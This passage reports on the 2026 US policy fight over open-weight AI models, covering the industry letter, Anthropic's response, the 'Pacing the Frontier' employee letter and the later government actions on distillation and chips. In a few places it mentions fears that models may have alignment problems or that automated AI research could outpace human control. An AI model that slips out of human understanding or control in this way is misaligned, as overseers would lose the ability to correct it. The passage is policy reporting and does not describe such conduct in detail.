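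The signers also wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This is a harder test to meet than the similar-sounding test of marginal risk, because a demonstrated harm has usually already happened. Kapoor and colleagues had asked for evidence of added risk, which researchers can gather by testing a model before anyone is hurt.

Willison was surprised that the companies defended distillation. They called it a common way to improve and evaluate models and part of a long tradition of learning from existing technology. Developers routinely distill their own models, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer a few weeks later. A law broad enough to cover Moonshot could have covered this work too, and it would have let officials restrict open models without mentioning openness. The signers accepted that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" were a legitimate concern and wanted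 targeted legal and commercial measures against them. They did not say whether they thought Moonshot had done anything unlawful.

The letter did not mention Moonshot or China, as Shepard (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. This made it easier to sign, because a company did not have to say whether it supported American open models or wanted to keep using Chinese ones.

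### Who signed

OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed over the first weekend. By 2 August Willison counted 235 companies, including Amazon, and the later list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has more than 270 names. None of the original 25 dropped out. The total somewhat overstates the number of independent signers because it lists Microsoft and IBM separately from their subsidiaries, GitHub and Red Hat.

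In 2023 OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were absent from both Mozilla's statement and the AI Alliance. In 2026 all three signed, leaving Anthropic as the only large closed developer missing. Mozilla, the Linux Foundation, Nvidia and Palantir, which sells data software to the military and intelligence agencies, had already signed at launch. EleutherAI and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, signed later. Goodfire's researchers need access to weights, and Beren Millidge wanted safety researchers to defend open release because of that need.

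Many other former allies did not sign, including LAION, Creative Commons and Open Future, which had lobbied in Brussels with EleutherAI and Hugging Face. The Open Source Initiative, the Free Software Foundation and the Electronic Frontier Foundation did not sign either. The organisers may not have asked them, and the list was not open to individual professors. By contrast, civil society groups and academics signed the March 2024 joint letter to the Commerce Department, and no company that sold AI models did.

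The signers also had varied financial interests. As Shepard pointed out, Nvidia sells more chips when AI use grows, whoever makes the models. DoorDash used Kimi for some internal tasks, and two House committees were investigating the company for using Chinese models. European companies such as Siemens, SAP and Nokia signed a letter about American leadership, and so did the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. No Chinese model developer signed it. Michele Catasta, the president of the coding company Replit, told Fortune that a ban would set an "awful" precedent.

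### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good".

His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He argued that this danger does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services.

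He also feared that people would misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models themselves might have serious alignment problems. He thought open models could pose a higher risk because developers lose control of them. But a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, and it would only protect companies like his from competition.

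Amodei wanted three other measures. He wanted the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. He also wanted it to deter industrial-scale distillation, which he said lets Chinese laboratories build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. Finally, he wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker models from startups and universities. He wanted the tests to be global and thought China might agree to some of them, since it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

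He agreed with much of the companies' letter, including its arguments about access and customer control and its call for targeted measures on distillation. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. Like the Center for AI Safety, he gave the example of biology, where he feared defence would be much slower than attack. He thought tests should settle such questions.

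Amodei could honestly oppose a ban on open models as a category and still support rules that would remove some of the strongest ones. Tighter chip controls would slow the Chinese laboratories that built most of the strongest open models. Open models would also have more trouble passing mandatory tests, as they would have had with the assessments that OpenAI proposed to NTIA in 2024.

### The critics

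Much of the criticism came while Anthropic was still silent. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the White House on AI, wrote that Anthropic and its allies "won't stop until they kneecap open source". Bill Gurley of the investment firm Benchmark thought the company simply did not want the competition. Kai-Fu Lee, whose Chinese company 01.AI builds open models, was more interested in Anthropic's missing signature than in those on the list.

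The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*, which quotes all three, makes the better argument that supporters of open weights were opposing a ban on Chinese models in July with much the same case that critics had made against restrictions on Anthropic's models in June. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not practically check nationality across a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off for everyone for nearly three weeks. It complained that other companies' models could already do what worried the government. About 100 security experts wrote in an open letter that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and cited the order as a reason not to rely on American models.

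The Next Web also answered its own objection by noting that Anthropic had asked to keep selling a model it controlled and could withdraw, which is different from publishing one that anybody can copy. The two positions are consistent, though the article called the combination "extremely convenient".

The accusation about motives is harder to settle. An unnamed source told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Neither report directly contradicts Amodei, since the first does not name Anthropic and restricting Chinese companies does not necessarily mean banning open weights. The Decoder noted that the Times was also suing OpenAI over copyright.

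Anthropic had a commercial reason to resent K3 if Kratsios was right about where K3's abilities came from. But signing the letter would have done the company very little harm, as OpenAI and Google found, and refusing lost it goodwill. Its refusal is therefore stronger evidence that it really disagreed with the letter than its rivals' signatures are that they agreed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* described the company as the only one of the three still openly defending a closed business model that all of them depended on.

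### Pacing the Frontier

The next day, employees of companies building frontier models published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that no company or country could risk slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

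The 2023 pause letter asked laboratories to stop training at once. The employees asked only for the ability to slow down later, so people who disagreed about whether a slowdown was needed could all sign. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* praises this wording but also reproduces a complaint from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless people stop building it. Soares thought the signers were "softpedaling" the danger. He compared them to engineers who know a bridge might collapse but announce that it could greatly improve commutes.

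The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison counted 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Dean Ball also signed, although he had just complained that open weights slow AI progress. That complaint was about a slowdown nobody had chosen. He wrote that he did not know whether a deliberate slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent.

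About 120 current and former employees had backed SB 1047 in 2024, some of them against their employers' position. About eleven times as many signed this time, but signing was less risky because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The signers were still a small minority of staff. Using LinkedIn's figures for company size, Andrew Trask estimated that 9.8 percent of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and DeepMind.

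| Company | Letter on open weights | *Pacing the Frontier*, by the evening of 28 July |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Did not sign | 546 employees; the company endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Signed over the first weekend | 350 employees; the company endorsed it |
| Google | Signed over the first weekend | 199 employees |
| Meta | Signed at launch | Employees including its chief scientist |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Signed over the first weekend | "Conspicuously missing", according to Mowshowitz |

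### How OpenAI could back both

In their letter, the companies wanted governments to leave people free to publish and use weights. The employees wanted governments to be able to slow the training of more powerful models, and their letter does not mention open weights. When OpenAI endorsed the employees' letter, it said it hoped to work with other laboratories "and the open-source community" on the tools.

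Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI's researchers had helped shape the pacing letter, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. He wanted governments, rather than any one company, to hold the tools and make the decisions. OpenAI told The New York Times that both open and closed models had a role, and that the progress of Chinese open models was a reason for a national framework, not a case against openness. It had already published gpt-oss, so a ban on open weights would have affected its own work. Neither letter required OpenAI to publish its best models or to slow down alone.

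The positions could still conflict if governments ever used the tools. A government can slow the next round of training by controlling computing power, even if copies of older weights are in circulation, because most people using them lack the hardware to train a successor. But if published models became good enough to do AI research themselves, an agreement among a few companies would no longer cover everyone able to develop more advanced models. Governments would then have to decide whether restricting publication was still premature, and the signers of the two letters might disagree.

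Axios sorted that month's statements by what their writers feared. Huang and Mark Zuckerberg, who published an essay on 28 July in favour of wide access, feared that a few companies would control AI. Amodei and the pacing letter's signers feared that dangerous abilities would spread faster than anybody could contain them. This division fits the executives fairly well but not the organisations. Meta employees signed the pacing letter on the day of Zuckerberg's essay. Google signed the letter on open weights less than two weeks after Demis Hassabis, head of its DeepMind laboratory, proposed a federally overseen body to test frontier models before release. The pacing letter is about the speed of development, and someone who feared a monopoly could agree with it as easily as someone who feared proliferation.

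Dividing people into two camps had worked better when the main question was whether to publish weights. By July 2026 people were also arguing about tests, chips, distillation and the speed of development, and a company could have different allies on each issue. Amodei agreed with Huang's letter about targeted action on distillation but disagreed with it about defenders. Just Security opposed banning Chinese models and supported testing all models, open or closed. This was close to the position of Amodei, whom many people had taken for an opponent of open weights.

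### What Washington did

The administration did not adopt a ban. In early August the White House finished a framework under which companies could voluntarily submit closed models to the government before release. The framework explicitly placed no restrictions on open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. The framework also fell far short of the mandatory tests of all capable models that Amodei had wanted.

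The New York Times attributed the retreat to an outcry from Silicon Valley, which included private messages and calls as well as the letter. Nvidia had also launched an alliance for open security tools on 27 July, which grew from 37 members to more than 230. The outcry probably contributed to the retreat, but officials had stopped similar plans in 2025 without any such letter. Industry officials also doubted that Trump would take harsh action before Xi Jinping's visit in September.

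Washington did act against particular companies and uses. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese developers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious" distillation, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). In October, the Department of Homeland Security made public an order banning DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies' computer systems. The order did not apply to private companies. It dated from late July, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*, so officials had adopted it around the time the letters appeared.

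In October, Anthropic reported new defences against distillation, such as hiding more of its models' reasoning and banning tens of thousands of accounts. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, the company said these defences had cut the amount of reasoning text outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 percent. Sacks suggested that such defences could reduce the need for government action. Zhou also reported that the US government had not added any Chinese company to the Entity List over distillation by mid-October, and that bills to keep Chinese models out of federal and defence work had not become law.

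In November officials discussed requiring American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to Reuters's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The requirement would apply to companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. Reuters had earlier found a US government website using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations. As of 18 November the administration had not decided on the plan. The requirement could still discourage companies from using Chinese models without forbidding it, much as Ball had described in July.

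Two days later, the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published the results of their investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had to spend $5 billion to remove. It warned that Chinese developers were starting to charge large commercial users, and that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The comparison is limited because China cannot switch off weights that Americans have already downloaded, so they would depend on China only for later versions.

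The committees cited Anthropic's findings on GLM-5.3 as evidence that Chinese models were catching up in hacking ability. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), their 12 recommendations included barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, but also an American open-weight initiative. Even lawmakers hostile to Chinese open models wanted Washington to support American ones, as the companies had asked in July.

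The measure most likely to affect open models concerned chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to block Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Chip controls had been first on Amodei's list, but the letter on open weights did not mention them. Moonshot usually publishes a major model every six months. It expected the wait to grow to a year or more if it lost its overseas computing power entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). American companies could still use its models but would get new ones less often.
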